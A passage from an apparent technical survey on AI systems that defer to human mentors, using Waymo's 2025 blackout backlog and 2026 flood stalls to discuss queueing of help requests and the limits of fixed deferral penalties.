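Several other conditions would be hard to meet in practice. The learner must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The mentor must answer every question immediately, and its policy must stay fixed, unlike that of a radiologist who gets tired. The mentor doesn't have to be the best possible, but the learner is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so a mentor's carelessness can carry over to the learner.

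### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and tested whether help is always available. Waymo designed its self-driving cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask for confirmation before crossing, so they are not pure imitators that have to infer when to stop.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation around the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage and the number of dark lights. It eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the number of requests or the length of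 the delays.

A backlog can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can handle 25 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the rate to 40, 150 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and a car that requests help at that point will wait six minutes.

Many requests for help can arrive at once even when the average rate is low. If 1,000 cars each ask for help in 1% of minutes, independently of one another, there are about 10 requests a minute and rarely more than 20. If they all ask for the same reason, 1,000 requests can arrive in the same minute while the average is still 1%. Off-nominal cases such as power cuts and storms are especially likely to affect many cars together.

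Most methods in this section don't account for this problem. Joshi and colleagues use a constant penalty for each deferral, Danesh and colleagues use a fixed penalty for each step the expert takes, and the theorems limit only the total number of questions. If the penalty rose with the length of the queue, a system would defer less when the queue was long and save its requests for the cases where an expert would help most. Such a system would need a good estimate of how much the expert would help, which is hardest to get for rare cases.

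Waymo responded by changing when its cars request confirmation from staff. It had introduced these requests as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This corrects over-deferral if most of the requests were unnecessary, but it also removes a safeguard if some of them prevented mistakes. Waymo has not reported how often staff told a car to do something different from what it had planned.

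Stopping is usually harmless for a robot arm, but a car that stops in traffic affects everyone behind it. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One of them stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

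Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing the whole fleet in advance avoids a rush of requests for help, but it works only for hazards that people can forecast.
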